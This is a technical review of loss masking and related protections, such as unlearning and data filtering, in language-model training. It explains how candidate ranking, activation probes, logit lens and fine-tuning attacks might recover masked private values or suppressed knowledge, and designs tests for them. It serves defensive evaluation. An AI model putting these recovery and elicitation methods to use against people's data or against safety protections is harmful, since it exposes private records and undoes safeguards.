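In tests with 20 MedCase records, the average nAUC was about 0.3 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and about 0.8 for those with 410 million or more. With so few records, chance alone can produce nAUCs up to about 0.26. An nAUC of 0.8 usually corresponds to an AUC of 0.9, meaning a diagnosis from training outscored a held-out one 90% of the time.

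This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models learned to link the masked identifiers to the diagnoses. The 20 diagnoses were training targets, so the model may have become more likely to give them after any identifier. This would also raise TRA, since the reference model trained on different cases. Swapping the identifiers of two training patients would distinguish these explanations, because only a learned link would make a diagnosis more probable after its own patient's identifier than after the other's.

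A variant of APEX provides clearer evidence. The model had to produce a portal number for each of 1,000 applicants. A rule that the text never gave determined each number from details in the application. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could do well in training only by memorizing each applicant's number. After long training on one such rule, the target models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters reproduced the right number for 15–20% of applicants, given only the name and application number. The reference models reproduced none, and the target models got none right for applicants outside the training data. A model that only favoured numbers seen in training would rarely match the right number to the right applicant.

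When the rule was easy, the model learned to calculate the number and memorized almost nothing by the point where training would normally stop. A masked value is therefore most at risk when it is the best predictor of the text after it. A patient's identifier adds little to the prediction of a diagnosis that follows from the clinical case, but the model may use the identifier if the case is ambiguous.

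Rare records can also leave unusually strong links. In one experiment, researchers mixed 20 MedCase records into 2,000 job applications and trained a model with 160 million parameters. The target model's probability for the medical answers was more than 4,000 times the reference model's, compared with about five times when the target model trained on the 20 records alone. The job applications kept the validation loss falling, so training continued long enough for the model to memorize the medical records. The researchers ran this test only once, and the effect did not appear in larger models, which learned the main task within one or two passes.

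These experiments measure how strongly a model links a masked key to the text trained after it. They do not test whether an attacker can recover the key. An attacker who knew a diagnosis could use the link to rank a list of patients, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not try this. The identifier format allows about 4.6 billion values. Without a shorter list, an attacker making five million requests a day would need two and a half years to test them all, and many identifiers would probably fit the diagnosis by chance.

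The link may also involve only part of the key. In APEX, the prompt gives both a name and an application number. If the model relies on the name to recall the portal number, changing the application number will have little effect on the portal number's probability, so an attacker won't be able to recover the application number by ranking candidates.

### Goldfish loss and other defences

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared ways to reduce memorization, including goldfish loss, which masks a fraction of the target tokens. Models trained with goldfish loss generally scored close to the undefended model. For the 70-million-parameter model on the essays, the worst nAUC among the four scores was 0.71 without a defence and between 0.52 and 0.67 with goldfish loss. For the 1-billion-parameter model on MedCase, the worst nAUC with goldfish loss was between 0.68 and 0.79.

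Their own method, TRAP, adds a penalty for each target token whose TRA exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$-\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + w \max\big(0,\ \text{TRA}_t - \epsilon\big)$$

At $w = 1$, the penalty cancels the ordinary gradient on such a token. A larger $w$ pushes the token's probability down.

The table compares this with goldfish loss, differential privacy, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. "Rare numbers" is a set of 2,000 job applications, 20 of which have a random four-digit "favourite number" as the answer. Each entry gives the worst nAUC, then the loss on held-out text. Lower is better for both. The table shows one of the low-leakage settings for each method.

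| Method | Essays, 70 million parameters | MedCase, 1 billion | Rare numbers, 160 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss | 0.52; 3.59 | 0.68; 2.38 | 0.72; 0.025 |
| LoRA | 0.21; 3.36 | 0.24; 3.11 | 0.17; 0.010 |
| Differential privacy | 0.17; 3.73 | 0.18; 3.93 | 0.14; 0.050 |
| TRAP | 0.12; 3.55 | 0.24; 2.92 | 0.08; 0.015 |

Without a defence, the held-out loss was 2.28 on MedCase and 0.012 on the rare numbers. TRAP therefore greatly reduced memorization, but it made the model somewhat worse on MedCase. Because there were few records, differences among the lowest MedCase scores could be due to chance.

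Goldfish loss leaves most of the six tokens in a typical MedCase diagnosis as training targets, so its results do not show that masking a complete secret fails. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test a mask over the whole diagnosis, because they left out every method that relies on labels for the sensitive tokens.

TRAP could in principle make candidate ranking harder, because its penalty applies to the targets after a masked value. Suppose the suffix has $L$ tokens and each has a TRA of at most $\epsilon$ after the true value. Then

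$$p_{\text{target}}(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, v) \le e^{L\epsilon}\, p_{\text{ref}}(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, v)$$

Under the bound, the suffix can't be much more probable after the true value than it would be in a model that never trained on the record. But the bound doesn't cover the other candidates, so the true value would still stand out if training made the suffix much less probable after all the wrong ones.

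Too strong a penalty can itself cause a leak. Some of the strongest TRAP settings made training passages less probable than held-out ones, so an attacker who knows this can look for unusually low scores. The TRAP experiments also did not include an attacker who adapts to the method by training their own comparison models.

### Evidence from text classifiers

No published study appears to have tested whether candidate ranking recovers masked values from a language model. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* states that using identifying words only as context improves predictions without a significant risk that the model will memorize and repeat them. But candidate ranking uses those improved predictions and doesn't require the model to repeat anything. The masked watermark trigger that still produces an ownership notice raises the same concern.

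The closest test of recovering the input itself comes from text classifiers. A classifier learns to predict a label from a text, such as a review's rating. It is never trained to predict the text, so the words have much the same role as a masked prompt. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) describes an attack that fills in missing words from a training text whose label the attacker knows. At each gap, it tries every word in the vocabulary and keeps the one that makes the known label most probable. This signal can be too weak if the text appeared only a few times in training, so the attack also penalises common words, which the model tends to favour.

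A later paper, *Deconstructing Classifiers* (2023), shows how weak the signal from a single label can be. The researchers planted a canary made of unrelated words in a set of Yelp reviews. To recover the word "towels", an exhaustive search had to consider all 22,413 tokens and keep 7,137 of them. When the candidates came from a language model, those numbers fell to 3,066 and 1,016. The language model helped much less with "internship", for which the search had to keep 5,004 candidates.

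A label reveals much less about the prompt than a long answer does, because many different texts share the same label. A chatbot's response may contain a diagnosis, a date and a treatment, each of which could help identify a masked name in the prompt. A language model can suggest likely names or words, but it can't narrow down a random code, so the attacker has to try every possibility or find a list from another source.

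## Probing internal activations for masked information

An attacker who has the weights can examine the model's activations, which may contain information about a masked value even if that information barely affects what the model writes. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Kosireddy and Lucas suggest probing as a next test of loss masking, but no published study appears to have used a probe to look for a particular loss-masked value.

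### How a probe works

To train a probe, a tester needs texts with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The tester runs each text through the model without changing its weights and saves the hidden state $h$ at one position in one layer. A linear probe then predicts the label $y$ from $h$:

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. Some probes are small neural networks with a hidden layer, which lets them detect more complicated patterns.

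A high score on new texts means that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, but not necessarily that the model uses this information. The score on the probe's own training texts means very little, because a linear probe with more inputs than training texts can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. This would be the case with a hidden state of 2,000 numbers and 1,000 training texts.

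### When the value is in the input

Suppose a tester runs "Call Ana at 4417 before noon" through the model and trains a probe to read the number from the hidden state at "before". The probe may succeed, but it could also succeed on a model that never trained on Ana's record, because the number is in the prompt and attention carries information about it to later positions. Its success is therefore not evidence that the weights retain information about the masked number. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) discusses this problem under the name "text inversion".

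Tests of a model's output can go wrong in the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on bank customers' queries that included invented four-digit codes. The loss excluded the query but covered the response, which repeated the code. After each code had appeared 64 times in training, the model correctly produced every code that was in its input. But when the researchers put a different code in the input, the model produced that one every time. When they hid the code, the median exposure was below 1.2 bits, close to the 1 bit expected by chance.

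They also trained a model with the code removed from the query but kept in the response, and the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 bits within 16 appearances. A response that copies a number from a masked prompt may therefore be less dangerous than it looks, because the model can learn to copy the number without memorizing it. When the query gave the code in a disguised form, exposure generally fell between these two extremes.

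### Designing a valid probe

A valid test has to rule out both the input and the probe itself as the source of the answer. For masked phone extensions, it could work like this:

1. Invent 2,000 employees, give each a random four-digit extension, and write a record for each with the extension masked and ordinary text after it.
2. Leave the extension out of the input. Run "Call Ana at" through the trained model and save the hidden state at "at" in several layers.
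3. Train the probe on 1,000 employees and test it on the other 1,000. Splitting by sentence instead could put Ana in both groups, and the probe could then learn her extension from its own training data.
4. Repeat the procedure on a control model, trained on the same records with different random extensions. A probe for the original extensions should do no better than chance there.
5. Repeat it on a model trained without the mask. If the probe fails on this model too, its failure on the masked model is not evidence that the mask worked.

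Tests on real records need another comparison, because the surrounding text may reveal the masked value. For example, a prescription for insulin suggests diabetes. The tester can train a classifier on the text alone and count only the probe's improvement over that classifier.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave the probe a control task with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives their measure, selectivity, as

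$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. For the phone records, the tester could assign each employee a fake extension that never appeared in the model's training data. A probe that predicts the fake extensions as well as the real ones is memorizing them itself.

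*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the model's representations, and not only the probe, may contribute to success on random labels. Its control task gave each distinct word a random part of speech, and its probe scored 74.48%, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real task. If the representations do help with the random task, this gap, called selectivity, understates their contribution. Comparing against a control model avoids this dispute because the probe and its labels stay the same and only the masked values in the language model's training data change.

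Random labels can also control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states in a chain of reasoning could help a model solve a task. States early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other. A tester working with hospital records could similarly shuffle diagnoses among patients on the same ward to check that a probe detects more than the ward.

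### Values that occur only once

Probes work best when many examples share each label, but most secrets belong to one person. If the tester trains a probe on 1,000 employees with random four-digit extensions, only about 10% of the employees in the test group will have an extension that appears in the training group. The probe has no examples of the other extensions, so it can't learn to recognize them.

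The tester can instead train a separate probe for each digit. With 1,000 employees, there are about 100 examples of each possible first digit. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so an accuracy above about 12% on the 1,000 test employees would be unlikely to be luck. If the probes were right 25% of the time for each digit and their errors were independent, they would get the whole extension right about once in 256 tries:

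$$0.25^4 \approx 0.0039$$

This is 39 times the chance level. But the digit probes work only if the model represents the digits similarly for different employees. If the model stored each extension as a separate association, the probes might have nothing to learn from.

Any trace of 4417 is more likely to be in how the model responds to 4417 as an input than in the hidden state at "at", because the mask removes the training to predict 4417 at that position.

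A tester could look for masked extensions by running complete employee records through the model, half with the right extension and half with another employee's. The probe would learn to distinguish right pairs from wrong ones on some employees, and the tester would try it on others. Every record contains an extension, but the text doesn't reveal whether it is the right one. The two labels are the same for every employee, so it doesn't matter that each extension is unique. The wrong extensions have to come from the training data, or the probe might only learn to recognize numbers that the model has seen.

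Probing is similar to candidate ranking, but it uses a classifier trained on the model's activations instead of the model's probabilities. It might detect masked information that is represented too weakly to change the ranking.

### Patients' names in clinical BERT

Kosireddy and Lucas propose to follow *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021). Lehman and colleagues took hospital notes in which placeholders had replaced patients' names, and filled the placeholders with random names from US records. They then trained BERT on the notes and tried to discover which conditions each of 27,906 named patients had. The names were ordinary training text, with no loss masking or other protection.

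Their first method used the template "Mr. John Doe is a yo patient with", followed by a blank. They ranked possible conditions by how well BERT predicted them in the blank. For their second method, they ran a sentence containing a name and a condition through BERT and trained a small neural network to classify the pair as right or wrong. They trained this probe on 5,000 patients and tested it on 5,000 others.

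The table gives the AUC for their base model. For the first four rows, this is the probability that a condition the patient has scores higher than one they don't have. The researchers took one list of conditions from billing codes and the other from a program that finds medical terms in the notes.

| Test | With the patient's name | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Template, billing codes | 0.614 | 0.926 from how common each condition is |
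| Template, terms in notes | 0.529 | 0.933 from how common each condition is |
| Probe, billing codes | 0.917 | 0.932 without the name |
| Probe, terms in notes | 0.946 | 0.956 without the name |
| Probe for whether the name was in the notes | 0.508 | 0.498 for BERT without training on the notes |

The probe reached an AUC of 0.917 with the patient's name and did slightly better without it, so it was mostly learning which conditions are common. The high score is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Even the original BERT, which had never trained on the notes, scored 0.860 with the name and 0.917 without it.

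To remove the effect of common conditions, Lehman and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 200 conditions. The average AUCs ranged from 0.439 to 0.577, close to chance. But each condition in the rarest group occurred in only two to five patients. After they split the patients in half, the probes for these conditions had very few positive examples to learn from, so their failure is weak evidence that the information was absent.

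The third method tested whether a patient's name had an embedding closer to those of the patient's conditions than to those of other conditions, as it should if the model had linked them. With BERT, the names were slightly farther from the right conditions on average. With older models that store one fixed vector per word, the names were slightly closer to the right conditions when the researchers added the patient's name to every sentence. These fixed vectors more closely resemble the input embeddings that a masked token can change.

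The researchers made the task much easier by training one version of BERT only on sentences that directly stated each patient's name and conditions. With the terms from the notes, its template score was 0.784 with the name and 0.595 without it, which they take as a sign that it memorized some of the links between names and conditions. With the billing codes, the name made no difference.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that simple methods mostly failed to recover sensitive information, but that stronger attacks might succeed. Only 0.3% of the sentences in their notes mentioned a patient's last name, so the attacks had little to find even in an unprotected model. If the same probes failed on a model trained with loss masking, the tester could attribute the failure to masking only after showing that the probes worked on an unmasked model.

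Probing and scoring also work differently in models that predict text from left to right. BERT reads in both directions, so the probes could use a special token at the start of the sentence that attends to everything after it. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at the start contains nothing about later words, so the probe has to use a position after the name and condition. Conditions of different lengths are easier to score, because a left-to-right model gives a proper probability for a phrase of any length. With BERT, Lehman and colleagues could compare only conditions with the same number of tokens. They also warn that left-to-right models such as GPT-2 may memorize more.

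Kosireddy and Lucas would need new data to run this kind of test. They put the same signature in all 100 emails, so a probe would have no second value to distinguish it from.

### Reading activations without a trained probe

The logit lens doesn't need labelled examples. A language model normally converts its final hidden state into scores for the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

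$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ converts the activations into token scores, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. This gives a ranking of possible tokens at that layer, which can include a secret that occurred only once. If the secret spans several tokens, the attacker has to read each one separately.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested the logit lens on words that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. Each model had to infer its word from the hints in its training data. The researchers averaged the logit-lens probabilities over each response and excluded words the model had written.

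With one guess for each of ten responses, the logit lens found the secret word in 35% of the models. With five guesses per response, it found the word in 75%. But a separate language model that read only the hints found the word in 95% of cases with one guess per response, so the result isn't evidence that the activations revealed more than the hints. Masking or removing a word may not hide it if the surrounding text implies it. Using random codes as the secrets would avoid this problem.

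The researchers used layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there. A tester who doesn't know where to look could search every layer, but this makes a false match more likely. It would be safer to choose the layer using a model trained without the mask, then test that layer in the masked model.

The logit lens may also be poorly suited to masked values, because it relies on the model's output weights, and masking a token removes the direct training to output it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) describes a variant that compares a hidden state with the token embeddings. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, the input embeddings might work better for a masked token, because later predictions still train its input embedding. The paper's strongest attacks started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let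 it continue, without using activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained language models called activation oracles to answer questions about another model's activations. On the secret-word models, an oracle gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. They also tested oracles on models fine-tuned on biographies of 100 invented people. They ran only "My name is" and a person's name through these models, so an oracle couldn't read facts about the person from the input.

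The oracles identified attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An open model used as an oracle without training scored about 5%. Many attributes belonged to only three to five people, too few to train an ordinary probe. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about these facts with over 80% accuracy. The oracles therefore missed most of what simple questions could recover, even though the facts were normal training targets.

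These results make a failed reading hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what activations represent from what an oracle can put into words. Karvonen and colleagues report that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, so it can also give a false alarm. A tester should ask the oracle the same questions about a control model and check whether it names the masked value more often for the model that trained on that value.

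### Recognizing toxic text

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest probe results on models trained with loss masking, though they tested for general understanding, not particular values. They took OLMo 1B, an open model with little exposure to toxic text, near the end of its pretraining and trained it on about 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. A classifier scored each sentence, and they masked those it rated possibly or definitely toxic.

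They trained linear probes on the last layer to recognize toxic comments from a separate dataset, using 8,000 comments for training and 2,000 for testing. They also had each model continue 2,000 prompts and measured how toxic the results were. They compared the masked model with three others:

- The original OLMo 1B was the least toxic but also the worst at recognizing toxic comments.
- A model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences was no better at recognizing them, so exposure to Reddit alone didn't explain the improvement.
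- A model trained on all the Reddit text without a mask was better at recognizing toxic comments than the original, but it produced much more toxic text.

The masked model recognized toxic comments better than the model trained on everything, and its output was less toxic. Both differences remained after instruction tuning. In a smaller experiment, adding more toxic text improved recognition in both models but raised the masked model's toxicity much less than the other model's.

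The probe's input included the comments, which was appropriate because the aim was to measure how well each model processed toxic text. All the models read the same comments, so the difference between models is evidence that masked text changed the weights.

### Facts about authors whose names were masked

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn about a person without learning to write their name. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on descriptions of invented authors with the names masked, then asked it questions that included the names. GPT-4o judged the answers.

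| Model | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Without the mask | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |

The masked model usually wrote "he" or "she" instead of the name. The original model had not been trained on these authors, and its 57.5% came from copying names out of the questions. The drop to 4.1% therefore mostly shows that the masked model stopped copying names, and is weak evidence about whether an attacker could recover a name from the weights.

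The correct answers are more concerning because the model may have linked the masked names to the facts that followed them. Such a link would help an attacker rank candidate names. But some questions contain other clues, such as the genre of an author's books, so the researchers would have to swap names between authors to confirm the link.

### Categories and particular values

Learning to recognize toxicity is very different from memorizing a particular toxic comment. A model can learn the category from thousands of masked sentences, and a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit of information. A random four-digit code carries 13.3 bits and may appear in only one record. We therefore can't infer from a probe's toxicity score, high or low, whether anyone could recover a masked comment.

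Wang and colleagues want masking to leave knowledge of the category, whereas Rathi and Radford would count it as a leak.

A diagnosis is harder to classify, because diabetes is a category shared by many patients but the fact that Ana has it is private. An attacker could train a probe on patients whose diagnoses they know, then apply it to the model's activations for Ana's name. This is much easier than finding a unique code, because other patients with diabetes provide training examples. Lehman and colleagues tried this with a separate probe for each condition and found almost nothing, but a model that had trained on Ana's name more often might give a different result.

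## Fine-tuning a model to bring masked content back

An attacker who can fine-tune a model might restore a masked subject or draw out values that prompting missed. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from models protected by methods other than loss masking. The main exception is Rathi and Radford's study of masked medical text, which tested recovery of a whole subject rather than particular values.

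### Relearning and elicitation

Fine-tuning attacks differ in what the attacker trains the model on. In relearning, the attacker trains it on the protected content itself, or on more text about the same subject, and measures how much training it takes to restore the capability. In elicitation, the attacker trains it on other records of the same type and then asks for values that were not in the new training data. For example, an attacker who knows 1,000 phone extensions could train the model to state them and then ask it for Ana's.

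If a model states 4417 after relearning on Ana's record, it may have learned the number from the attacker. Wang and colleagues found in *Pandora's White-Box* that newly taught text is often easy to extract. Elicitation avoids this problem. If the extensions are random, knowing 1,000 of them doesn't help anyone guess Ana's, so a success rate above chance shows the model had already stored the values.

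Relearning measures how much effort an attack takes, but the result is hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that the measurement has no reliable baseline. A model that regains an ability after 500 steps of training may have had it all along, or may have learned it quickly from scratch. Some defences also make fine-tuning slower without removing any information.

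To get a baseline for a masked value, the tester could train one copy of the model on the true value, "Call Ana at 4417", and another on a false one, "Call Ana at 4418". If models learned the true values faster across many employees, the original model must have kept a trace of them despite the mask.

### Masked medical text

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their test subject because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to suppress knowledge of medicine while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and they masked the loss on these tokens in one series of models and removed them in another. For a third series, they dropped every document that a separate classifier judged to be medical.

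Before fine-tuning, all three methods suppressed medical ability. The largest removal model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but lost little ability in other subjects. When the researchers asked how adults get botulism, the masked model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

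They then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did, using the learning rate that got it there in the fewest steps. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on chosen text and preserve them on other text. The table gives the results for the 1.8-billion-parameter models.

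| Protection | Medical tokens the model read | Medical tokens it trained to predict | Fine-tuning needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | All | All, before unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | Those in the remaining documents | Those in the remaining documents | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | All | Only those the classifier missed | 3 |
| Token removal | Only those the classifier missed | Only those the classifier missed | 13 |

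Fine-tuning took twice as long to bring medical content back after masking as after document filtering, and more than four times as long after removal as after masking. Document filtering probably did worst because medical words are so widespread. Its classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. More than half of the documents therefore stayed in the training data despite containing medical words.

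The RMU model's loss on medical text started about three times as high as the removal model's, but dropped steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning. A model's loss before an attack therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will resist one.

The exact ratios may not apply to other models or subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep biology out of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 85 million tokens of biology text to restore a model trained without the biology articles, compared with 13 million for one protected by RMU. The ratio was 6.5, whereas Rathi and Radford found 1.5 for document filtering.

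### Why removal might hold out longer than masking

The masked model regained its medical ability with less than a quarter of the fine-tuning that the removal model needed. The simplest explanation is that it had already learned some medicine from the masked text in its input, a drawback that Rathi and Radford had anticipated.

But the removal model also has a handicap that has little to do with medical facts. Its training data had a placeholder wherever the classifier found a medical word, so normal medical prose is very different from anything it was trained on. The input embeddings of words that occur only in medical text have had almost no useful training, so some of the fine-tuning goes into teaching the model to process these words at all. The masked model can already process them, but may still be unable to predict which drug treats which disease.

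The classifier's mistakes may also do more harm under masking than under removal. Its labels disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Suppose a text says that doctors treated malaria with quinine, and the classifier marks "malaria" but misses "quinine". Both models then train on "quinine" as a target. The masked model has "malaria" in its context and can learn the connection between the two words, whereas the removal model has a placeholder instead.

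A control model could help separate these explanations. The tester would mask the same tokens but first replace each with a random medical word. This model would have no placeholders and would be familiar with the words, but would not have learned the right connections between them. If it regained medical ability as quickly as the masked model, familiarity with the words could explain the whole gap. If it took much longer, the masked model's advantage would probably come from real medical content, although learning wrong connections might also have slowed the control model.

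Rathi and Radford caution that loss on medical text is somewhat "privileged" by masking, because the mask acts directly on that loss. The masked model may therefore have a high loss even if it understands medical words fairly well. The same is true of the removal model, so this problem mainly affects comparisons with document filtering.

This is why they also tested the largest models with exam questions and open-ended questions. But they measured recovery during fine-tuning only by loss. The masked model might start answering medical questions correctly well before its loss matches that of the unfiltered model. If so, the table overstates how long the mask withstands fine-tuning.

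### What the medical models could still recognize

Rathi and Radford also trained linear probes on each model's activations to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models. A masked model can therefore recognize medical text even when it can't answer medical questions.

They suspect that the probes mostly detect whether training covered a token, which doesn't require understanding medicine. To check this, they trained probes on 61-million-parameter models to distinguish neurology articles from infectious disease articles. Probes on the token-filtered models did much worse than probes on the unfiltered or document-filtered model.

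Masking and removal had different effects when the largest models were trained to refuse medical questions and answer others normally. The removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the masked model refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered model. This difference makes sense if unfamiliar words help a model learn when to refuse, since the masked model had read the medical words and the removal model mostly had not.

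### Long attacks on models that never read the material

The longest of these attacks targeted models trained without the protected documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. They then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the removed subject.

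The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. A masked model might not do as well, because its training input included the material that was removed from theirs.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This text doesn't teach the protected subject, so any knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working.

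Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also tested two unlearning methods, one of them RMU, and found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the models' earlier performance. Even without fine-tuning, rephrasing a question or including five examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. A loss mask doesn't suppress anything the model has already learned to say, so unrelated training is less likely to undo its effect. The test is still worth running because it takes little compute and needs no protected text.

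A fine-tuned model can raise its score on a multiple-choice test by learning a shortcut, without recovering the masked knowledge. In the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. None of the defences resisted an attack that combined such abstracts with fine-tuning. A loss mask is unlikely to help here either, because the model can still learn from protected text as context.

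### Testing facts that the fine-tuning left out

Deeb and Roger designed their elicitation test for unlearning. They wanted to know whether unlearning removes a fact from the weights or only makes it harder to reach. Let $\theta$ be the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ the weights afterward, and $Y$ the answer to a question that nobody could guess. The fact is gone only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

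where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights should not depend in any predictable way on what the answer was. A loss mask meets the same standard when no prediction that counts toward the loss has the secret in its context.

To test this, they split a set of unrelated facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, after the model had supposedly unlearned both. They fine-tuned the model on $T$ and measured its accuracy on $V$. In most of their tests, $T$ had 628 facts and $V$ had 157. They compared the result with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

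$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. When the facts came from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that preserved the model's other abilities, which means most of the knowledge was still in the weights after unlearning.

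The results were different when the model had learned the facts by fine-tuning, using random birth years for invented people. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to no recovery, because the questions had four choices, so random guessing would give a recovery rate of 25% if the original model answered perfectly. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining.

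The random birth years also let them check that $T$ didn't reveal $V$. They took a model that had never learned any of the birth years and fine-tuned it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ over several training runs was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected by chance, and reporting the best run favours lucky results.

One experiment tested whether the attack works only when a model hides a whole category of facts, such as all birthdays. It used a model that hid the birth years of some people and not others. Training half of the model's layers taught it all the birth years, and training only the other half then taught it to suppress the chosen ones. Accuracy on the hidden facts fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

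### Eliciting masked values

The test needs some changes for masked values. An unlearned model could once state all the facts, and fine-tuning on some of them can lift the suppression of the rest. A masked model never learned to state the values, so it has no suppression to lift. Training it to write an extension after "Call Ana at" would also make poor use of any link between the number and the text that follows it.

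Multiple-choice questions, which Deeb and Roger also used, suit a mask better because the true value appears in the model's input. For each employee, the tester would list the right extension with three that belong to other employees. After fine-tuning the model on the answers for 1,000 employees, the tester would ask about 1,000 others. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, and a score above about 28% would be unlikely to happen by luck.

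The tester should also fine-tune a control model on the same questions. If the control model scores better than chance on the employees left out of the fine-tuning, the questions must contain clues to the answers. This could easily happen with real data. If a company assigns extensions in order of hiring, for example, the model could learn a rule from the first 1,000 employees and apply it to the rest.

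If the masked model also scores 25%, it may still have stored the extensions. Deeb and Roger note that their attack could miss facts hidden in separate places in a model. Masked values may well be hidden this way, because learning to use the trace of one employee's extension might not help with another's. A successful attack would therefore be strong evidence of a leak, but a failed one would be much weaker evidence against it.

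### Fine-tuning that revives copyrighted books

Some striking elicitation results involve books that language models saw in pretraining. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries from books outside the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors.

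For each passage, they drew 100 outputs and counted the words of the book that appeared in a match of at least five consecutive words, ignoring matches with text already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, the matched words made up about 7% of a book for GPT-4o. After training on Murakami, the average across the three models was about 49%, and the highest scores were around 90%. The longest match was over 460 words. But about three quarters of the matched words appeared only in matches of five to nine words, so the average overstates how much continuous text a reader could recover.

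The books can't have come from the fine-tuning data, and learning to write novels doesn't explain the long matches. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer released versions from before and after instruction tuning. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book by the same measure. The instruction-tuned version reproduced about 10% to 25%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 50% and 80%. Instruction tuning had hidden much of the text without removing it.

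These experiments didn't test masked models, so they don't show that loss masking fails. The results are relevant when masking misses a copy of a text. If a developer masks a book in one dataset but trains on an unmasked copy in another, the finished chatbot may refuse to reproduce the book but still be able to do so after fine-tuning.

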